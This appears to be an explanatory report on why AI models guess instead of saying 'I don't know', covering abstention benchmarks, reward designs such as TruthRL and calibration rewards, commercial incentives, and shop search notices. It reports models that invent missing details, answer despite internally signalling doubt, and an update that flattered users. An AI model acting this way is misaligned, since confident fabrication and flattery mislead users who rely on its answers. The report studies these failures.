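| DeepSeek R1 Distill (from Llama 3.3 70B) | 78% | 81% | 66% | 46% |
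| s1.1 (from Qwen 2.5 32B) | 75% | 80% | 71% | 43% |

On average, the models lost 24 percentage points of recall and gained 3 to 5 points of accuracy. They often made up the missing detail and then solved the problem. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The researchers suggest that the training rewarded definite answers too strongly.

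This explanation is uncertain because other causes could produce the same drop. The DeepSeek model was distilled, meaning it was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, so a reward for correct answers would have affected it only indirectly. It may have copied a habit of always reaching an answer. In Tülu, where the reward acted directly, recall barely fell. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of the company's ordinary GPT-4o, although these two are not a matched pair.

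All these models are now old. More recent results suggest that reasoning does not have to reduce abstention, and that what the training includes matters more. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes training two reasoning models on questions with missing information. This training did not make them worse at hard mathematics problems that did have answers. The share they solved in at least one of eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model.

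*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training models on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, rewarding them for handling either kind correctly and for repeating themselves less. After training, their average reasoning length on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 591.

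Another recent benchmark, which measured false statements rather than abstention, found hallucination rates of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The newer model may have had more knowledge as well as more reasoning, so the difference is only weak evidence about reasoning. The lower rate also does not contradict AbstentionBench, because a model can make fewer errors by giving more correct answers without ever abstaining.

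### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model that assigns every answer a 90% chance of being right will keep guessing at a confidence threshold of *t* = 75%, however clearly the prompt explains the rule.

But models often have some information about how reliable their answers are. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred replies. It can also be easier for a model to judge its limits than to answer correctly. OpenAI points out that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it can answer.

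Reasoning models sometimes express doubt in their intermediate reasoning and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt when they assessed that reasoning as well as the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't state when it is not. This is partly an objection to blaming test scores, because it places the failure between what the model computes and what it writes. But the same gap would be expected if training had rewarded the model for answering regardless.

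The reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues also had usable, if rough, information about which answers were reliable, but a bias against hedging hid it. The researchers found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The models then scored plain answers higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not.

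Training a model to abstain does not always teach it which questions it can answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, on 1,000 questions. It abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions and wrongly declined the rest.

It was also poor at selecting which ones to decline. The original model had answered 43.2% of those declined questions correctly, not much below its 49.1% on all the answerable ones. A larger version did little better, at 52.4% against 57.9%. Both had learned to say "I don't know" more often, but had learned little about when to say it. If they had mainly declined questions they were likely to get wrong, the first number in each pair would have been far lower, as it apparently was for GPT-5-mini.

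## Do commercial motives add to the guessing?

Commercial motives may well add to the guessing, but the public evidence is indirect. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in 2025, partly because users liked it in tests, and journalists have reported that the company judges the product by how often people return. Neither fact is about "I don't know" answers. Rival models also differ widely in how often they guess, and a motive all their makers share cannot explain much of that difference.

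### What the claim means

The claim is that companies could make their assistants admit ignorance more often but choose not to, because they expect users to leave and revenue to fall. It is wrong about a company that doesn't know how to train a model to abstain at the right moments. It is also wrong about a company if it neglects abstention only because it wants high scores on tests that give no credit for it. That motive is commercial too, since high scores help to sell models, but it doesn't depend on how users react to "I don't know".

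The penalty formula from the previous section can be extended to include the loss of users. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the company, a wrong answer costs it *L*, and an "I don't know" costs it *A*, because the user may give up on the product. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the company does better when it answers if

*p* > (*L* − *A*) ÷ (1 + *L*).

If the penalty is 3 for an error and zero for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, as before. If the penalty for abstaining is 1, the threshold drops to 50%. The company may also lose less from an error than the user does, because users often fail to notice errors. If the company loses 1 from either an error or an abstention, the threshold is zero, and the company does better on average when the model guesses than when it abstains.

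The dispute is therefore about the sizes of *A* and *L*, which outsiders cannot see. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- An A/B test could give two groups the same model with different thresholds for abstaining, then compare how often people return over several months. This would measure *A*.
- Internal records could show that a company dropped a more cautious version because people used it less.
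- Testers could compare the guess rates of a consumer app and a business product that use the same model and search tools. A purely technical cause predicts similar rates, while fear of losing consumers predicts more guessing in the consumer app.

### Xing's prediction

In a September 2025 essay for The Conversation, republished by Live Science, Wei Xing responded to the OpenAI paper on hallucination. Xing, who lectures in mathematics and physical sciences at the University of Sheffield, accepted that penalizing errors would reduce guessing but predicted that it would ruin ChatGPT. If ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, Xing wrote, users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon it.

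Xing did not test this on chatbot users, although the headline of Tangermann's Futurism report, *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, makes it sound like a research result. The closest thing to data in Xing's essay is an anecdote about an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that showed confident ones, even when the confident readings were wrong. The flags appeared in bad weather or during calibration, so people may have had other reasons to look less often.

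The 30% figure also seems too high. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classed about a quarter of ChatGPT messages as requests for information. Most of the others were requests for practical guidance or help with writing, and "I don't know" is seldom the right reply to those. If the assistant declined one in five requests for information, it would decline about 5% of all messages. The true share could be higher, because advice often depends on facts too, but reaching 30% would take a much more cautious assistant than the argument requires.

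Xing's scenario also treats "I don't know" as the whole reply. An assistant can say which part of the answer it doesn't know and give the rest, as a shop can admit it has no MTM watches and still show the customer a Luminox. Users who would leave after a bare "I don't know" might well stay for a partial answer.

### Doubt, trust and return visits

People trust an assistant less when it expresses doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

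The hedge helped the users but lowered their opinion of the product. The claim that commercial motives add to the guessing depends on this conflict of interest. A company may also count it as a lost visit when users look up a hedged answer elsewhere, as most people did in the trivia experiment.

However, both experiments measured whether people relied on particular answers, while Xing's prediction is about whether they keep using the product. Someone who checks one hedged answer elsewhere may still return more often because the unhedged answers have proved reliable. People can also visit less after noticing errors, as they did after getting bad search results in the Microsoft experiment. An assistant that guesses therefore risks losing users too, though more slowly and only if they notice its errors.

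### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case of user approval making an assistant worse involves flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

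OpenAI blamed the excessive weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. This weakened the other reward models that had limited flattery, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Some testers said before the launch that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests had liked it.

Commercial motives also played a part, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star republished as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the update, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, summarising the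 same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

The Times also reported that OpenAI later made the chatbot safer and that people used it less as a result. In October 2025, according to the investigation, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

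Flattery is a different fault from guessing, because a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without stating anything false. It can also invent a birthday in a neutral tone. The two faults overlap when an assistant agrees with a user's false belief. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI tested or rejected a version that said "I don't know" more often.

The case still makes the claim more plausible, because it shows that OpenAI had the means to act on such a motive. The company measured return visits and released a model based on them despite objections from its staff. If "I don't know" answers lowered return visits, the same process would favor models that gave fewer such answers, even if nobody at the company decided that the assistant should guess. But OpenAI reversed the update within days, even though this reduced usage, so return visits did not determine every decision.

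### Adverts in assistants

A subscriber pays the same fee however many questions they ask, while a company that shows adverts can earn more from each extra message. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for US users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the adverts, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing the answers.

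That promise does not cover the incentive to increase the number of messages. A company could keep every advertiser away from its answers and still train the model to abstain less if abstaining reduced that number. A wrong answer that led to follow-up questions would increase it, just as Bing's faulty results increased the number of searches.

Commercial motives could also reduce guessing. A user who reads "I couldn't find that" may reword the question several times, while one who gets a confident wrong answer may believe it and leave. A message that a product is unavailable can even be a good place for an advert, since the user may want an alternative. It is therefore hard to predict from the business model alone whether adverts make an assistant guess more. Comparing guess rates before and after adverts were introduced would be more informative, provided that the company did not change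 the model at the same time.

### When a shopping assistant lacks the product

Companies that run shopping assistants have a more direct interest in offering something. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus, the company's shopping assistant, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. This comparison has the same weakness as eBay's figures on null searches, because people who ask an assistant detailed questions may already be closer to buying. The figure also includes every purchase, whether the customer bought what they had asked for or a substitute.

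Amazon has since gained a reason to admit that it lacks an item. In April 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, which finds products that Amazon does not sell on other brands' websites and lets customers order them through the Amazon app. Such a tool lets Amazon say "we don't sell this" without necessarily losing the visit, which makes *A* smaller in the formula above. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can similarly send the buyer to another shop. But when OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for completed purchases, so it could not earn that fee on a product that no participating merchant had.

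Sales figures do not measure how these assistants respond when a customer asks for an unavailable product. A test could send each assistant three sets of requests: for products the shop stocks, real products it does not stock, and products that do not exist. The testers would record whether the assistant said the product was unavailable, labelled substitutes as substitutes, or described an imaginary listing. The first set would show whether it wrongly denied having products that were in stock. To isolate the commercial motive, the testers would also have to send the same requests to the same model, with the same catalogue but without the shop's sales instructions.

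### What a wrong answer costs

Guessing sometimes costs companies money too. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy.

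In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or about 812 with interest and fees.

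The ruling makes a business responsible for its chatbot's errors, but it is weak evidence that liability reduces guessing. The sum is trivial for an airline, and few customers will spend months on a claim of that size. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model. The lasting effect is probably on developers' business customers, who now know that they may have to pay for a false answer and can demand more reliable models. The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews goes further because it held the developer itself liable.

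Xing accepts that the incentives differ for businesses. Where a wrong answer can cost millions, as in chip design, it is worth paying for a system that checks its own confidence. The essay's conclusion, which also appears in Stuff, is that the incentives for consumer products "remain fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations". If Xing is right, models sold mainly for professional work probably guess less than consumer models.

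### Rival models on the same test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares how often rival models guess. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer that only an expert is likely to know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web or use other tools. Artificial Analysis tells them in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

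Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to mean the guess rate, with partially correct replies treated like abstentions.

The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In the 2025 study only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, on a revised test with 3,000 questions.

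The leading models' guess rates varied widely. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

A model with a low guess rate may still know little, so it helps to look at all its answers. The table combines these figures with those on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Some entries are calculated from the published rates and scores, and all are rounded.

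| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. Argon is better for someone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, and Fable is better for someone who can easily check the answers.

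### What the gap between rivals shows

The Gemini results support the first half of the claim. A company can build a leading model that rarely guesses when told not to, so the technology does not force rates of 50% or 59% on everyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic may lack Google's methods, or may have put their effort into other things.

The gap is harder to reconcile with the second half. All three companies want to keep users and increase revenue, so that motive cannot explain why one company's models guess so much less. If dependence on adverts were the main cause, Google should have the highest rate of the three, but it has the lowest. The idea that professional customers get more cautious models doesn't fit well either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects and a new standard for professional work, yet Astra guesses more than either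 Gemini model. However, professional users often supply their own documents, so they may care less about what a model recalls without them.

Comparing successive models from one company is more informative than comparing companies, because the business differs less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guess rate of 88% in late 2025. The next version's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and Argon's was 15% on the same version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both companies wanted to keep their users throughout, so something else must have changed, probably their training methods or priorities.

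OpenAI's rate then rose again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the revised test. The rise could be an unintended effect of other improvements, but a company might also make this change deliberately if it found that users disliked the more cautious model. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

Argon's caution meant fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it answered 50% of the original questions correctly, 5 points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. It may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, which would make those replies false denials. The test cannot show how many, because it doesn't include a follow-up prompt for the model's best guess. The lowest guess rate in Artificial Analysis' September results was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably abstained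 on nearly everything.

### A market reward for abstaining

Low guess rates now have some commercial value. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely model to hallucinate, though it was second to Argon. Artificial Analysis also includes the rate in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Under the weights it adopted in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding guesses counts for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

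The smaller weight is still enough to discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, gets 17 wrong and abstains on 18. Its guess rate is 17 out of 35, or 49%, and the two components add 6.5 + 2.6 = 9.1 points to its index score. Now suppose it guesses on 10 of the questions it had declined and gets half of them right. It then has 70 right and 22 wrong answers, so its guess rate rises to 22 out of 30, or 73%. The components now add only 7.0 + 1.3 = 8.3 points, so the model's score falls even though it answers five more questions correctly.

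But the test accounts for only 15% of the index, so a developer can more than offset the points lost there with gains elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra rose 5 points in the overall index while its guess rate went up.

Xing's other commercial argument was that guessing is cheaper because estimating confidence takes more computation. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested fits this, since answering twice roughly doubles the cost. The costs of the leading models don't follow this pattern. Carbon guesses far less than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its cost falls between theirs. Across the whole index, Artificial Analysis spent $7.76 per task on Carbon, $10.04 on Opus 5.5 and $6.25 on GPT-6 Astra, at standard prices. However, these are the costs of long working tasks, and the extra cost of judging a short factual answer could be too small to notice in them.

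### Why the scores may not apply to consumer apps

Artificial Analysis tested the models at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max", their highest setting, and the Gemini models ran at "high", the highest available for Argon. In September, GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 on "high" and 43 on the next level up, so the difference in settings is less likely to explain the gap. However, similar net scores can come from different mixes of right answers and guesses.

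The version of the test also matters. Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on the revised ones, though the model did not become more cautious between September and October. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version dropped easy questions and corrected ambiguous ones, and warns against comparing the scores directly.

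The largest uncertainty is about the products most people use. The test runs a model on its own and tells it to abstain when unsure. A consumer app adds web search and the company's own instructions, its users rarely ask for caution, and it may run a cheaper model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 went to paying and institutional users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, as well as to developers. Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested it. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that Google had given no date for a consumer release and was working on a distilled version to serve a billion users.

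A company that feared losing consumers could sell a cautious model to professionals and tune the consumer version to answer more freely. To test for this, researchers would have to ask the free apps the same questions, with search on and off, and compare their guess rates with those of the underlying models.

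## Which countermeasures work, and what do they cost?

Training a model to abstain has the strongest experimental support. In several experiments it cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lost some correct ones. Filtering out poor matches appears to cost little, since Walmart did it without a measurable loss of sales. The simplest remedy, a notice above the substitutes that says "we don't have it", has hardly any direct evidence, although an experiment at a grocery service suggests that this kind of honesty can benefit the seller.

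### Stating the absence before the substitutes

No published experiment seems to have added only a "we don't have it" notice to a page of substitutes and then measured trust, purchases and return visits. In the closest large experiment, Instacart, a US company whose workers collect customers' groceries from shops, tested warnings that items were running low on more than 840,000 customers. *Disclosing Low Product Availability* reports that customers were 25% less likely to buy an item when they saw the warning, but that over the long term the warnings raised customers' spending by 5.8% and how often they ordered by 5.7%.

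This is partly because fewer orders went wrong. Refunds fell by 3.7%, replacements by 2.9%, and poor ratings of replacements by 7.5%. The warnings would have looked like a failure in a test that measured only sales of the flagged items.

Instacart had more reason than many companies to tell customers that an item was unavailable, because they find out anyway when the delivery arrives without it. Not telling them only delays the disappointment and adds a refund. A shopper who searches Amazon for an MTM watch may never learn that Amazon doesn't sell it. Instacart's result shows that disclosure can increase repeat business, but the gain may be smaller where customers can't discover on their own that an item is missing.

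Shoppers who learn that a product is out of stock may still buy something else. Demczuk (2020) ran two experiments in which people chose a product that was either available or out of stock. Those who could not buy their first choice were more inclined to buy a second, unrelated product, apparently because they still wanted to complete a purchase. This only partly helps the shop, which has lost the first sale. Everyone in the out-of-stock group knew the product was unavailable, so the experiments do not compare telling people with keeping quiet.

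Scott suggests that some shops could earn money from a "no results" page by showing outside text adverts on it, provided that their search engine is good enough that the page appears only when the shop really lacks the product.

A vague warning can also reduce trust in good results. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a study of banners on search pages, a warning about the reputation of sources lowered people's average trust in accurate results. The study also questions whether any such signal can override people's habit of picking whatever ranks highest. A notice that names the missing thing, such as "We do not sell MTM watches", casts no doubt on the Luminox watches below it, so it may avoid lowering trust in them.

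Instacart shows that a company will volunteer that it doesn't have an item when hiding this would hurt the company itself. Otherwise, the pressure to disclose probably has to come from outside. After losing to Lush in court, Amazon removed the brand's name from parts of its site but still did not tell shoppers that it had no Lush products.

### Marking the words a search dropped

Google has tried several ways of showing that a result matches only part of a query. RBA's *Google offers to include missing search terms* (2018), a post on a British website about search, gives the example of a search for Eleonora broad beans from the supplier Tamar Organics. A page about other broad beans may rank well for that query. Google now prints "Missing:" and the absent word under such a result, so the user can see this before clicking.

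In late 2011, according to RBA, Google began routinely ignoring some of the words people typed. Searchers protested, and Google responded with Verbatim, an option that searches for the words as typed. People who used ordinary search still had to open a page to check whether it contained all their words. In December 2013 some users briefly saw the missing words crossed out, and a few years later Google introduced the "Missing:" label to disclose them. In 2018 it added a "Must include" link beside the missing word, which repeats the search with quotation marks around that word (Android Police, 2018).

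Google has a sensible reason for ignoring words in a query. Someone who half remembers a quotation wants the page with the correct wording, and an exact search would miss it. The label keeps this benefit and lets people who meant every word reject the page.

Explanations of search results work only if people see them. Google's "About this result" panel can list the search terms that appear on a page, but users have to open a menu to reach it. For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people without technical backgrounds about such features on Google and Bing. None had known the features existed, and one called them "so deeply layered" that they might never have found them. Many also thought Google's explanations were too broad or obvious, such as the statement that a result was relevant to searches from the United States.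 The interviews did not cover Google's "Missing:" label, which shows without a click which of the user's search words a page lacks.

A shop that relaxes queries could add such a label with almost no extra work, because its software already identifies which words to drop. For the television search described earlier, the page could read "No 50-inch Samsung LED TVs. Showing 46-inch and 55-inch models." An exact-match option would let a sceptical shopper check this.

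Exact matching should remain optional, though, because it leads to false denials when buyers and sellers use different words, as with the clock key. Google's experience suggests that companies may not offer it until people complain. The complaints to Google came from people who noticed the missing words, but shoppers who assume they chose a bad search term are unlikely to complain.

### A cutoff in the ranking

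A vector search can report absence only if it has a standard for "near enough", and raw similarity scores don't provide one. Rossi and colleagues built a component for Walmart that converts each score into an estimated probability that the product is relevant. It works in four steps:

1. The search engine turns the query into a vector and fetches the nearest products with their similarity scores.
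2. A small neural network reads the query's vector and sets the shape of a curve for that query.
3. The curve converts each similarity score into a relevance score that means the same for every query.
4. The system removes products below a single cutoff.

In the simplest version the curve depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. For a similarity score *x*, the probability of relevance is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*ax* + *b*)</sup>).

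Suppose two products, each matched to a different query, both have a similarity score of 0.7. If the network sets *a* = 20 for both queries, but *b* = −12 for the first and *b* = −16 for the second, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. A cutoff of 50% keeps the first product and removes the second, whereas any cutoff on the raw scores would treat them the same.

Walmart chose a cautious cutoff that kept 99% of the relevant products. Among about 700 queries whose first ten results changed, precision rose by 5.3% for the top five products and 4.0% for the top ten. In an A/B test, orders rose by 0.03% and sales fell by 0.11%, both well within the range of chance, so there was no detectable change in revenue.

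*LREF* (2025) describes a system at JD.com that deletes products it classifies as irrelevant, and reports more purchases per user and higher relevance ratings. The system also reorders the remaining products, so the deletions may not have caused these improvements.

A shop could show a "we don't have it" notice when its best match scores below the cutoff. Walmart's filter is not quite suited to this, because its training data counted a substitute as half relevant. In the search for Starbucks pineapple and passion fruit juice, the filter removed four of the five products raters had labelled irrelevant, but kept the two peach drinks they had labelled substitutes. A shop that had only the peach drinks would need a stricter cutoff for showing the notice than for deciding which products to display.

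Checking product attributes is another way to detect that a store doesn't have what a shopper wants. *Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the US retailer Target that combines keyword and vector search. The system works out the brand, size, gender, product type and category the shopper wants, and removes vector results that don't match. This raised the precision of the top ten vector results from 83.6% to 88.5%. If every candidate has the wrong brand, the filters can remove them all and leave an empty page.

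At that point the software could name the attribute that no product matched, as Kaplan's CO-OP did with its missing linguistics courses. Target instead treats an empty page as a "complete retrieval failure" and reports as a success that the new system roughly halved the number of such pages. Some of that reduction surely helped shoppers, since vector search can find a yoga mat for someone who types "yoge mat". But the figure does not separate those cases from pages that the system filled with products nobody had asked for.

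Retailers adopt filters without outside pressure because relevant results help them sell. But a filter only removes products, and a retailer that goes further and tells the shopper what is missing risks being wrong.

### How often would the notice be wrong?

How far people can trust a "we don't have it" notice depends heavily on the share of searches that are for missing items. Lamkhede and Das put that share at 13% or more on Netflix. At 13%, 1,000 searches would include 130 for missing titles and 870 for titles Netflix has. A detector that catches 80% of the missing titles and wrongly flags 5% of the others would issue 104 correct notices and about 44 false ones. Roughly 3 in 10 notices would therefore be false, even though the detector is right about 95% of the titles Netflix has.

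In general, if a share *m* of searches are for missing items and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of notices that are false is

(1 − *m*)*f* ÷ [*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*].

The table shows two variations per 1,000 searches.

| Missing items | Detector | Correct notices | False denials | Missing items with no notice | Share of notices that are false |
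|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 104 | 43.5 | 26 | 29% |
| 13% | Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 78 | 8.7 | 52 | 10% |
| 1% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 2 | 86% |

The stricter detector produces far fewer false denials but fails to flag 52 of the 130 missing titles. In a shop where only 1% of searches are for missing items, most of the original detector's "we don't have it" notices would be false.

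The right cutoff for showing a "we don't have it" notice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false denial does harm *F* and a missed absence does harm *M*, a notice is worthwhile when the probability that the item is missing exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). A shop that considers a false denial four times as bad as a missed absence should post a notice only when it is more than 80% sure the item is missing.

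Errors also tend to occur on the same kinds of query. Rossi and colleagues found rare brand names, numbers and misspellings in the Walmart searches where the filter removed the most relevant products. A search for an obscure brand that the shop stocks looks much like a search for one it doesn't, so a real detector may do worse on these queries than it does on average.

An empty list is also weak evidence that a collection lacks something. Rossi and colleagues tested their filter on a public set of Bing questions and passages that answer them. They looked at questions for which the filter rejected all of the first ten passages but a simpler cutoff kept at least one. For about 70% of these questions, none of the ten passages was relevant, so the filter was right to reject them. But the collection usually held an answer lower in the ranking. Across the whole set, 30% of questions had no relevant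 passage among the first ten candidates, and only 1% had none among the first 1,000.

Careful wording, such as "We couldn't find this", reduces the harm of a false denial. Naming the title the system guessed also helps. Someone who types "jaw" while entering a different film's title can ignore a notice that *Jaws* is unavailable. If the other results stay on the page, the notice may delay that person only a moment.

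Companies can measure these mistakes, and at least one does. *CPRM* (2024) describes a search service for mini-apps, small programs that run inside a larger app. Its developers track an "Error Filtering Rate", the share of removed items that were relevant. This is the item-level equivalent of the last column in the table. A new model cut this rate by 4.7% and slightly increased clicks in a two-week A/B test. A company that collects this figure could use it to decide when its notices are reliable enough to show.

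### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can train an AI assistant to abstain by changing what they reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, most of them at Meta, gave a model the following reward for each answer during training:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If everything except a correct answer scores −1, all four replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The three-level reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The average is then −0.75, so "I don't know" scores above it and becomes more likely. If the other three answers had been right, the average would be +0.75 and "I don't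 know" would become less likely. Training therefore favors "I don't know" when fewer than half of the model's answers to a question are right, the same threshold as in a test that deducts 1 point for an error.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it documents to consult. The abstentions and guess rates below are calculated from their figures.

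| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 85% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 99% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 45% |

Rewarding only correct answers almost eliminated "I don't know". TruthRL halved the errors but gave 3.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, it gave 7.8 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model rewarded only for correctness, and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. With another model, Qwen2.5 7B, and no documents to consult, it gave 10.0 fewer correct answers per 100 and 57.7 fewer wrong ones.

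Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost 1.1 correct answers. Raising it again, to +0.5, lost a further 6.1 correct answers but removed only 3.6 more errors.

Later work reports even larger reductions in errors. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model with a setting, *c*, that controls how readily it abstains. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the error rate fell from about 79% to about 9%, while the share of problems solved fell by only about 3 percentage points. These figures imply that the model declined roughly 73 more problems per 100, most of which it had been getting wrong.

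This kind of training can also make a model abstain too often. When the same researchers trained a smaller model with a more conventional method, it learned to abstain on every question in the training set. With their own method, the smaller model solved 21% of the questions and abstained on 58%.

Whether a company would choose such training depends on how much it loses when a user reads "I don't know". Suppose the company values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at −1. On the CRAG results in the table, TruthRL is the better choice only if the company values an abstention above about −0.7. A company that thinks "I don't know" drives away almost as many users as a wrong answer would keep the model that guesses.

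### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state how sure it is and let the product decide when to withhold an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>,

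where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, measures how far the confidence was from the outcome.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 30% confidence | 0.51 | −0.09 |

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states *q* = *p*. That reward is then *p*<sup>2</sup>, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

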